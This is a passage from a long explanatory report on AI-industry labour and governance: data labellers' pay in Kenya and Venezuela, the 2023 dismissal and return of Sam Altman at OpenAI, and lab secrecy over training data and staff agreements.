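After the cancellation, the workers no longer had to read the text, but they lost income. Most moved to projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit material, which had made up nearly a third of their regular pay, and others lost their jobs. One employee told Perrigo that they had objected at the time, because the work was "a way to provide for our families". If the publicity did hasten Sama's decision, it helped end badly paid work but did not lead to better jobs.

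### Venezuelans and the shrinking supply of tasks

Demand for labelled video rose sharply in 2017, when the big car makers began spending heavily on self-driving cars. Venezuela's economy was collapsing at the same time, and many well-educated people there had internet access and needed dollars. MIT Technology Review reported that by mid-2018 about 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with the platforms Hive Micro and Spare5 and made up 75 percent of their workforces.

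Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, the refugee Hao visited in Colombia, had studied oil and gas engineering. She joined a labelling platform called Appen as a student, left Venezuela in 2019 and took up the work full time after she fell ill with diabetes. She averaged $70 a week for a while, but then more people joined and tasks became scarce. By 2022 she earned $6 to $8 in some weeks, less than the $10 minimum for withdrawals, though occasionally she made $300 in a few hours. She had only seconds to claim a good task, so she left an alarm on at night to wake her when one appeared. After missing a $100 task while out for a walk, she went for walks only at weekends.

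Hourly rates usually leave out this waiting time. Someone who earns $4 an hour for ten hours of tasks, but has to watch the screen for another thirty, earns $1 an hour overall.

In 2020 Scale AI's platform, Remotasks, offered Venezuelans what looked like more secure work through a programme called Remotasks Plus, with minimum hourly wages and bonuses. Within months it stopped paying for work beyond 60 hours a week. Scale cut the bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the programme in April. Many workers said they never received their final payment, while Scale said its records showed nothing outstanding. Hernández later tried the standard platform and earned 11 cents in two hours, including time spent on a tutorial. Scale said workers in Venezuela averaged a little over 90 cents an hour.

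Tasks have kept getting scarcer, partly because AI can now do some of them. In *Venezuelan AI workers* (2025), Fuentes says there are fewer every year and that she sometimes waits weeks or months for one. Another version of the report, *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them*, gives her pay as 5 to 25 cents a task.

### The fieldwork behind *Feeding the Machine*

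*Feeding the Machine* (Cant, Muldoon and Graham, 2024) draws on hundreds of interviews from more than a decade of research. It describes Mercy, a content moderator in Nairobi who was reviewing a video of a fatal car crash when she recognised her grandfather among the dead. Other people had also posted footage of the crash, so she had to keep reviewing it from new angles.

*The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller account of the research in East Africa. In April and May 2023 the team visited two Sama offices in Nairobi and one in Gulu, in northern Uganda, and interviewed 46 workers and managers. Sama had invited the team and arranged most of the interviews, so workers may have held back criticism. The team also found current and former employees without Sama's help, some of whom had lost their jobs during attempts to form a union and had more reason to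 be critical.

Managers said most employees had yearly contracts, but most of the workers said theirs lasted one to three months. Between projects, Sama put people "on the bench" without pay, sometimes for months. One payslip in Kenya showed basic pay of 23,805 shillings a month, 13 percent below Sama's own estimate of a living wage. Workers who missed their targets sometimes had to work late or on Saturday without pay. Several interviewees said male managers demanded sex in return for jobs.

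Workers who had been at other outsourcing firms also told the team that Sama was one of the better employers. A manager estimated that it paid 10 to 15 percent above the market rate. Some workers had used their wages to pay off debts, continue their education or support their parents and siblings.

The researchers belonged to Fairwork, a project based at Oxford that scores employers out of ten and shows them the results before publishing. Sama scored 0 in August 2023. By December it had raised basic pay to the living wage, lengthened its standard contract to a year and stopped monitoring workers' screens, and its score had risen to 5. The team confirmed the changes with some of the workers. Sama had already corrected some of the worst conditions the researchers found there by the time *Feeding the Machine* came out in 2024.

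### Pay, alternatives and the charge of exploitation

Whether these workers earned little for where they lived depends on which local standard is used. Fuentes made $200 to $300 a month in Colombia, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Venezuelan migrants paid incredibly low wages to train generative AI algorithms*.

| Worker | Reported pay | Local comparison |
|---|---|---|
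| Junior labeller on the OpenAI project, Nairobi | $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax | $1.52 an hour, the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi |
| The same worker, by month | 21,000 shillings, or about 29,600 with the bonus for explicit material | 27,469 shillings, Sama's estimate of a living wage for 2022 |
| Fuentes, Colombia | $200 to $300 a month | $209 a month, the minimum wage |
| Average Remotasks worker, Venezuela | A little over 90 cents an hour | About $30 a month, the minimum wage in spring 2022 |

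Venezuela's monthly minimum wage is a poor test of fair pay, because nobody could live on it. A Remotasks worker could earn that amount in less than a week, so the comparison makes the company look generous. The monthly figures from Nairobi are more useful. The labellers there earned slightly more than what Sama considered a living wage, but only because they got a bonus for reading about rape and murder.

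The workers took home roughly a tenth to a sixth of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid. Sama had other costs, so the gap doesn't show that it made a large profit, but it does suggest that OpenAI could have afforded much better pay. OpenAI valued the whole partnership at about $150,000, which would buy 12,000 hours at the agreed rate. Doubling a take-home wage of $1.50 for those hours would have added about $18,000, plus tax. Within a year of the contract's end, OpenAI was discussing a valuation of $29 billion with investors.

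Defenders of the industry answer that people take these jobs because the alternatives are worse. Mike Volpi, whose firm invested in Scale AI, said labelling data in an air-conditioned internet café was a better job than pulling a rickshaw. For Sama's ordinary work, there is unusually good evidence that he was right. Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama’s Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, randomly assigned low-income applicants to training and a job referral, training alone, or neither.

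The trial had 1,115 participants, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*. About two and a half years later, those with training and a referral earned 37 percent more than those who got neither, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Women gained most, earning 60 percent more. Training alone made no difference, so the benefit came from the job. The researchers assigned people at random, so the gains can't be explained by Sama picking applicants who would have done well anyway.

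But the trial ended in 2020, before Sama worked for OpenAI, and the people Sama hired did tasks such as tagging images, so it can't show whether a higher income made up for months of reading about child abuse. Applicants can compare a low wage with their other options, but they can't weigh the risk of psychological injury if nobody tells them what they will have to read. In CMSWire's *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him*, Mathenge said that getting any work during the pandemic was "a blessing in itself", and that he and his colleagues were proud of what they had done for ChatGPT. He can be right about both and still have a grievance about the pay and the counselling.

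A deal can also leave both sides better off and still be unfair. A driver who finds a stranded motorist in the desert and charges $10,000 for a lift has improved the motorist's situation, but most people would call that exploitation. Data workers are often in a similarly weak position. Sama's managers told Muldoon and colleagues that the company might have 40,000 applicants at any time, and 1,000 experienced workers waiting unpaid for work. Anyone who complained was therefore easy to replace.

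The contractor has little power either, because clients can move the work to another country for a small saving. If Kenya alone forced wages up, some jobs would probably move abroad. This is a reason to make the client responsible for pay, since it chooses the contractor and has the money. Muldoon and colleagues found that some of the better conditions at Sama existed because clients had asked for them.

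There is a strong case that OpenAI's Nairobi contract was exploitative, even if the workers had no better offer. OpenAI could have paid more at trivial cost, while the workers suffered the injuries and lost income when the project stopped. In Venezuela, the best evidence of exploitation is that Scale recruited people with promises of steady earnings and then broke those promises. The case for exploitation is much weaker for ordinary image labelling at Sama, especially since the reforms of 2023.

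### From cheap clicks to expert work

As chatbots improved, labs needed people who could spot mistakes that most readers would miss, so they now hire doctors, lawyers, scientists and programmers through firms such as Mercor and Surge AI. These experts write difficult problems and checklists of what a good answer must contain. Software can then use a checklist to score thousands of a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which makes an hour of expert work worth far more to a lab than an hour of simple labelling.

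In October 2025 Mercor said it had more than 30,000 experts, who earned over $85 an hour on average, and paid them more than $1.5 million a day. That averages about $50 a day each, or 35 minutes' work at that rate. Presumably some worked full time while many others had no work, so even well-paid experts can't count on a steady income.

Some people who train chatbots earn less than expert rates. Anthropic, which uses Surge, told AFP that it requires pay of at least $16 an hour. That is far more than Sama's workers got, but slightly less than California's minimum wage. The Pulitzer Center describes people who joined Mindrift, a platform that pays for each accurately completed task, and then went weeks or months without tasks. Mindrift was celebrating its 10,000th member at the time, and said the number of tasks rose and fell with demand.

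American data workers have sued Surge, accusing it of classifying employees as independent contractors, which would deprive them of benefits and other protections. Sama has faced repeated lawsuits over low pay and post-traumatic stress, according to 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence*.

The main court case in Kenya concerns Facebook's moderators rather than AI training. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* recounts how it grew out of Perrigo's reporting on Sama. Meta, which owns Facebook, argued that Kenyan courts could not hear claims against a foreign company, but Kenya's Court of Appeal let the moderators' case proceed in September 2024. AI labs also hire through contractors, so a final judgment that Meta, as the client, owes these workers something would worry them too.

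Workers have also organised. In May 2023 about 150 of them voted to form the African Content Moderators Union, TIME reported. A newer group in Kenya, the Data Labelers Association, is campaigning for a code of conduct that would guarantee an employment contract and fair pay. Freelancers on a platform find it harder to organise because they rarely meet and the platform can block any of them. When annotators in North Africa fought pay cuts of more than a third, Remotasks threatened to ban anyone who took part in "revolutions and protests". Fuentes and other Venezuelans on Appen helped each other by sending links to tasks so that more of them could claim the work.

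The low-paid platforms have improved only a little. Fairwork (2025) rated 16 online work platforms, partly from a survey of 776 workers in 100 countries. Appen scored 3 out of 10, Remotasks 2, Clickworker 1 and Amazon's Mechanical Turk 0. A zero means the researchers found no evidence that the platform met their standards, which doesn't prove that it broke them. Only four platforms could show that most of their workers earned at least the local minimum wage, and none of the four specialises in data labelling. The survey sample was not representative, so it can't give a reliable average wage.

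Hao and *Feeding the Machine* therefore still describe a large part of data work, and probably most of the people who do it. Fairwork estimates that recent improvements at the platforms it rated will affect about two million workers, many times the number of experts registered with Mercor, though many of them do translation or design rather than data work. But workers paid $2 an hour are only part of how labs train their newest chatbots, which depend increasingly on expensive specialists.

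Nobody outside the industry can give exact proportions, because contractors hide much of the workforce. In *How Big Tech hides its outsourced African workforce*, Wangari and Vaidyanathan report on a new map of outsourced technology workers in 39 African countries. Some contractors did not fully comply when workers made legal requests for the data held on them. The labs could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing how many hours of work they buy in each country and how much of the fee reaches the worker.

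## What the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman shows about control of OpenAI

OpenAI's directors had the formal power to overrule anyone at the company, and on 17 November 2023 they dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he was back in his job, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Karen Hao and Keach Hagey both use the episode to judge how OpenAI governs itself. They largely agree on what happened but not on why the board acted. Several of the people involved have since testified under oath, so outsiders can now check parts of both accounts.

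### A board that owed investors nothing

OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit in 2015 because they did not want a single profit-making company to control superintelligence. They had also considered a government project and an ordinary start-up, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written during the crisis. When they needed investors' money in 2019, they put a for-profit company under the nonprofit, much as the Mozilla Foundation owns the company behind the Firefox browser.

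OpenAI capped what these investors could earn. Those in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and its duty was to the mission of making sure AGI benefits humanity. The board could dismiss the chief executive or stop work on AGI, even if that made the investors' stakes worthless.

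In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The three outside members were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. The board once had nine members, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI #12*, but Altman let three allies leave without replacing them. This reduced the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four.

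The outside directors depended on the chief executive for most of what they knew about the company. McCauley testified in 2026 that OpenAI had built its structure to resist investor pressure, but that the structure depended on the company's leaders to keep the board informed, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the trial. Most of the board's complaints about Altman concerned this dependence.

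### What the directors said Altman had done

Hagey gave the fullest list in an extract from *The Optimist* that the Wall Street Journal published in March 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to review risky releases. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the extract, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. That breach was at least partly Microsoft's, but Altman did not tell the directors about it, so they could not respond.

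The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that invested in young companies. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* retells how one director discovered by chance in the summer of 2023 that the fund's money was not going to the investors they expected. It then took months to establish who the owner was. Altman said that he did not benefit from the fund and that the arrangement was temporary, for tax reasons. Even if that was so, the directors needed to know about his ownership to judge his conflicts of interest.

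The most serious accusation was that Altman invented one director's opinion of another. Toner had co-written a paper, published in October 2023, that presented Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's. Hagey reports that Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board. McCauley had said no such thing. This is harder to explain as an innocent mistake than misremembering how many enhancements a committee had approved or forgetting to mention a test in India. Directors can't supervise a chief executive if they can't trust what he tells them about each other.

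Altman had a real case for removing Toner. Sutskever testified under oath in October 2025 that it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article, and that he had supported removing her at one point (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Altman could have argued openly for her removal, and he might have won.

Hagey also reports complaints from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department saw no need for the safety board to review the GPT-4 Turbo model, but the company's top lawyer denied saying so. After she criticised Altman's management, he brought the head of human resources to their private meetings until she promised not to share her criticisms with the board.

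### Five days in November

The four directors voted to dismiss Altman in a 15-minute video call on Thursday 16 November, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. When they told him the next day, he asked "How can I help?" and promised to support an interim chief executive. He changed his mind within hours. The board had also removed Brockman as a director, and Brockman resigned from the company.

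In public the board said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It made Murati interim chief executive but did not tell her why it had fired him, although much of its evidence came from her. In Hagey's account, the directors stayed silent largely to protect her as a source. If so, the plan failed badly. Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes.

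On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told employees that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and called it a breakdown in communication. Employees now had a senior executive's assurance that Altman had done nothing grave, and the directors did not correct him.

Sutskever says in his deposition that the directors also held a call that weekend with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was "very unhappy" about the idea. The other directors were much more open to it, but the proposal failed because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

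At another meeting, OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and said its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. She was right about the legal design, since the nonprofit owed its duty to humanity and could in principle decide that humanity would be better off without the company. But the executives had spent years building it, and almost all their employees stood to lose their jobs.

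On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered to set up a new research division for Altman and Brockman. Platformer reported that by Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of OpenAI's employees, including Murati and Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless both men came back. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced Altman's return. D'Angelo stayed on as a director, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

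### How good the evidence against Altman was

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker in April 2026, based partly on roughly seventy pages of memos that Sutskever had compiled for the outside directors. In his deposition, Sutskever said that his memo on Altman was 52 pages long and that he had written another about Brockman. On the first page of the Altman memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent the memo in a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew of the board's discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

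Sutskever's memo looked less solid when OpenAI's lawyer questioned him. He said that most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. He had written that the start-up investor Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, but his only basis was Murati's account of a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Murati was also his only source for a claim that the payments company Stripe had in effect fired Brockman, and he never asked Brockman. He did not speak to the lawyer whose advice Altman had supposedly misreported either. "It didn't occur to me," he said of checking with the people he named. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

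Sutskever's memo therefore adds little independent support for the incidents that Murati described. But Murati has now given her own account under oath, in recorded testimony. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports her saying that Altman would tell one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person". Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports her testimony that he had not told the truth about whether the new model needed a safety review. The board's strongest complaints did not depend on Murati. Toner found out about the unapproved enhancements herself, and McCauley knew what she herself had and hadn't said about Toner.

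In the deposition, lawyers also questioned Sutskever about two sentences from Hagey's extract. He confirmed that he had been waiting for a board that could replace Altman, meaning one with a majority "not obviously friendly with Sam". He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year. He denied Hagey's claim that he had expected employees to cheer, saying he had not expected them to "feel strongly either way". Hagey's account of events held up better than her account of his thoughts, as one would expect, because he had not spoken to her for the article and she relied on other people.

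Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. His criticism of Altman is more credible because it could have cost him money. His remark that the board was inexperienced and rushed the process calls for more caution because it helped OpenAI's side, though the events of that weekend support it.

Farrow and Marantz had many more witnesses. They told the New Yorker's radio programme (WNYC Studios, *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*) that they had spoken to more than a hundred people close to Altman, and to Altman himself more than a dozen times. They found no single act that explained the dismissal, but many small ones, some of them trivial. For example, Altman had apparently claimed to have been a champion ping-pong player, which colleagues remembered because he turned out to be one of the worst in the office.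 Altman said this was probably a joke.

Accumulated complaints like these are hard to weigh, because a hundred people who worked with any chief executive could probably list many broken promises, and some of the critics had become competitors. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) mentions memos from Dario Amodei and Sutskever, who both now run rival labs. But Toner and McCauley, who do not run rival labs, described the same behaviour. Altman partly accepts the description. According to Farrow, he spoke of being a people pleaser and of having changed over time.

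### Safety, misconduct or a feud

In the first chapter of *Empire of AI*, Hao attributes the dismissal to an ideological split among OpenAI's leaders. According to Big Think's summary of her account, everyone wanted AGI to benefit humanity, but Altman's side thought only a for-profit company could raise enough money to build it, while the other side thought private capital would interfere with that purpose. Hagey puts more weight on power struggles, the startup fund and Altman's alleged untruths.

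Hao has some good evidence for a dispute about safety. Sutskever told three directors that he did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI", according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an adaptation of her book in The Atlantic. The day after the dismissal, Sutskever told employees that it was necessary to ensure OpenAI built AGI that benefited everyone. Toner and McCauley both had ties to effective altruism. The directors' interest in merging with Anthropic also suggests that they trusted it with the technology more than they trusted Altman, although they discussed the merger only after his dismissal had thrown OpenAI into crisis.

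But a board that mainly wanted to stop OpenAI from selling products would hardly have chosen Murati to run it, because she had helped launch ChatGPT. Shear, who had no part in the decision, said the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", only a pattern of behaviour relating to Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). She had said much the same two years earlier, when she told a podcast that all four directors had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024).

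Hagey's and Hao's explanations overlap, because several of the alleged untruths were about safety reviews. Directors who cared about safety would see that a false report about a missing approval had kept the review from working as a check, which others might have dismissed. Hagey's account of why the board acted fits the evidence better than Hao's, but Hao's helps explain why these directors took the matter so seriously.

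Personal grievances also played a part. Altman had promised both Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki that they could direct OpenAI's research, and Hagey writes that this was when Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman. Murati resented that Brockman, who reported to her, went over her head to Altman. These quarrels help explain who brought evidence to the board and when. They don't show that the evidence was false, since people who fall out with a colleague often know what he did.

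### Why the board lost

The employees' threat to leave better explains why Altman came back. They had a strong financial reason to want him, because they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale at risk. Microsoft's offer to hire them made the threat believable. The board could not make 700 people come to work, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. The board therefore lost even though it had the kind of legal control that DeepMind's founders never got from Google.

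Money was probably not the only motive. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own shares that Saturday, and that he later backed Altman's return to save the company from destruction. Murati gave a similar reason. Employees had also heard no explanation from the board, and McCauley testified about reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff about an "evil coup".

Observers disagree about whether a better explanation would have saved the board. Platformer thought the board could never have won against such a popular leader. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI could easily have carried on under someone else if Altman had not threatened to destroy it. The directors could at least have disclosed the false report about McCauley, which did not come from Murati and could be understood without technical knowledge. Some employees might then have hesitated to sign, but they would still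 have had the share sale and Microsoft's offer to consider on Monday.

### Musk v. Altman

Much of the sworn evidence exists because Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024. He accused them of betraying the nonprofit mission he had helped fund. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company and send up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public. OpenAI called the suit an attempt by Musk, who had his own AI company, to hurt a competitor.

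Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, and that Musk had sought such control. When asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk had suggested that it might pass to his children. Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest and told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The claim against Microsoft was also dismissed. Because of the time limit, the jurors never had to decide whether the founders had broken their promises, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains. The verdict also doesn't establish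 whether the directors' accusations against Altman were true.

OpenAI's other main answer is a review the new board commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 the company said the firm had found a breakdown in trust and concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't compare the firm's reasoning with the testimony.

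### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company but dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. In October it instead turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation can receive more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

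New investment has probably reduced the Foundation's percentage since then. During the trial, a lawyer for Microsoft put the Foundation's stake at about $200 billion. That was a little under a quarter of the $852 billion OpenAI was then worth. He asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits hired by Musk's side, whether there was any part of its mission that OpenAI could not afford to pursue. Schizer replied that it could have had more money if its board had done its job. He thought the nonprofit had given up valuable rights, in 2025 and in a 2023 deal with Microsoft, without properly assessing what it got in return.

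The Foundation mainly gave up the profits above the old caps on investors' returns. If OpenAI is moderately successful, the Foundation may do better with a quarter of the shares than by waiting for investors to reach their caps. But if AGI makes the company extremely rich, the Foundation will get far less than under the old arrangement, which the founders had designed for that case.

The Foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set further conditions for not opposing the conversion. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and its chairman, who cannot be a director of the company, can attend the company's board meetings. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least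 two directors who did not sit on the company's board. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained similar commitments on safety and a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state.

The safety committee's access to meetings is a sensible response to what went wrong before 2023, because its chairman no longer has to rely on Altman's word about what the company has approved. The overlap between the two boards is a weakness, since most of the Foundation's directors would be checking their own decisions. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

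The conditions also do little to stop employees and investors from forcing a future board to back down. The old board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but employees and a business partner who could take their work elsewhere forced it to retreat. An attorney general could sue if OpenAI broke its commitments, but a court could not order its researchers to stay. Employees and investors, including Microsoft, now own about three-quarters of the company, with no cap on what they can earn, so they would have at least as much reason as before to resist a board that put safety ahead of the share price.

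## What the labs keep secret, from training data to staff agreements

OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what their chief executive was doing, and people outside the labs know much less than the directors did. The labs withhold much information about how they build their models, what data they train them on, what they know about the dangers and what their employees think. The danger of publishing model weights explains only some of this secrecy.

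### How the models are built

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to produce fake news and spam. It released the model in stages, starting with a version less than a tenth of the full size, and published the whole model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But from the start it told other researchers the model's size and the source of its training text, about eight million web pages that Reddit users had recommended.

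When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, anyone could pay to use it, but the technical report left out the model's size, compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected this to change. OpenAI had warned in its 2018 charter that it would publish less because of safety and security concerns, but not that it would do so to stay ahead of rivals.

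This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to explain what they observe. A university researcher who wants to know why a chatbot answers worse in Swahili than in English can test the answers, but can't check how much of its training data was in Swahili.

Karen Hao's broader charge is that companies shape the science because they employ most of the people who do it. Two former OpenAI employees support part of this. Miles Brundage, who left in October 2024, said the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research, Fortune (2024) reported. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues trying to publish work on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. Both men were talking only about OpenAI, and a specific finding that it had suppressed would be stronger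 evidence. Brundage added that people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype, which is how Emily Bender and Alex Hanna treat them.

The best measure of secrecy across the industry is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have compiled since 2023. They give each company a point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. In the latest edition, from December 2025, IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. The average was 40, a significant fall from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025).

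Part of that fall comes from changes in the test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers raised the standard for several indicators and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. All four scored badly, while the other nine companies averaged about 49. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) reports that seven of the thirteen companies, including OpenAI and Google, wrote their own reports for the index, while the researchers assembled Anthropic's from what they could find.

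xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. They share nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. The institute concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to care about it, rather than on incentives common to the industry. That is too quick. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers are likely to ask where the data came from. A note in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also gives Hao a small piece of evidence, since one of the index's own researchers went to work for Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores.

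### Where the books came from

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed two book collections, Books1 and Books2, totalling 67 billion tokens, but not the titles in them. Authors who later sued the company suspected that the books came from pirate libraries. OpenAI had deleted both collections in 2022, and in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over internal messages about the deletion.

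Lawsuits have revealed more about training data than the labs have volunteered. In a case against Meta, the court unsealed messages in which employees discussed downloading books from the pirate library LibGen. According to one document, press coverage of this could weaken Meta's "negotiating position with regulators". Meta therefore had at least one reason for secrecy that was unrelated to misuse.

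The case that went furthest was *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors brought in 2024. In his June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books in 2021 and 2022. Buying or licensing them would have meant what Dario Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

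Judge Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, as was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic's legal risk therefore came from how it had acquired the books, which the plaintiffs could establish only by suing.

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. The agreement settles only claims about past copying. It doesn't license Anthropic to train on the books in future, and authors can still sue over its models' output. American law sets damages of at least $750 for each work and up to $150,000 when the copying is wilful, so a trial could have cost Anthropic from about $360 million to $72 billion, more than it could have paid.

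The settlement paid nothing for most of the seven million copies. Some were duplicates, and it covered only books with a standard identifying number and a timely American copyright registration, which many foreign and self-published authors don't have. The settlement also cancelled a trial at which Anthropic's employees would have had to explain their decisions in public.

Companies have a reasonable commercial argument for hiding how they choose and mix their training data, which affects the model's quality, but not for hiding the titles of the books they use. The administrators of Anthropic's settlement published a searchable list so that authors could check for their books, and the list doesn't show rivals how Anthropic filtered the text or how often each book was used in training. Cory Doctorow, who defends copying the web to train models, could support publishing such a list without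 changing his mind about copyright.

### Shares in exchange for silence

A confidentiality agreement stops a former engineer from describing an unpublished training method. A non-disparagement agreement can also stop the engineer from calling a published safety report careless. Companies often ask for this second promise when they offer severance pay, which the employee can turn down.

OpenAI's version was harsher because it put at risk what employees had already earned. Much of their pay was a form of equity that vested, or became theirs, over several years of work. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that people leaving OpenAI risked losing their vested equity unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he stood to lose about $1.7 million.

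Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. He may have signed them without reading every clause, but his answer did not address the more important problem, which is that the threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Nobody can count the criticisms people withheld while the terms were in place. Within days OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from their promises.

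Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Its cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in July 2024, after a public accusation, and said the company would stop using the clauses and would not enforce existing ones.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked the labs to allow criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to protect people who go public after other channels fail. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members. But a hotline that reports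 to the company is of little use to someone who thinks the company ignores complaints.

OpenAI requires its suppliers to ban retaliation and give their workers a safe way to report problems. In a letter that summer, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, senators asked whether OpenAI followed the same rules itself.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

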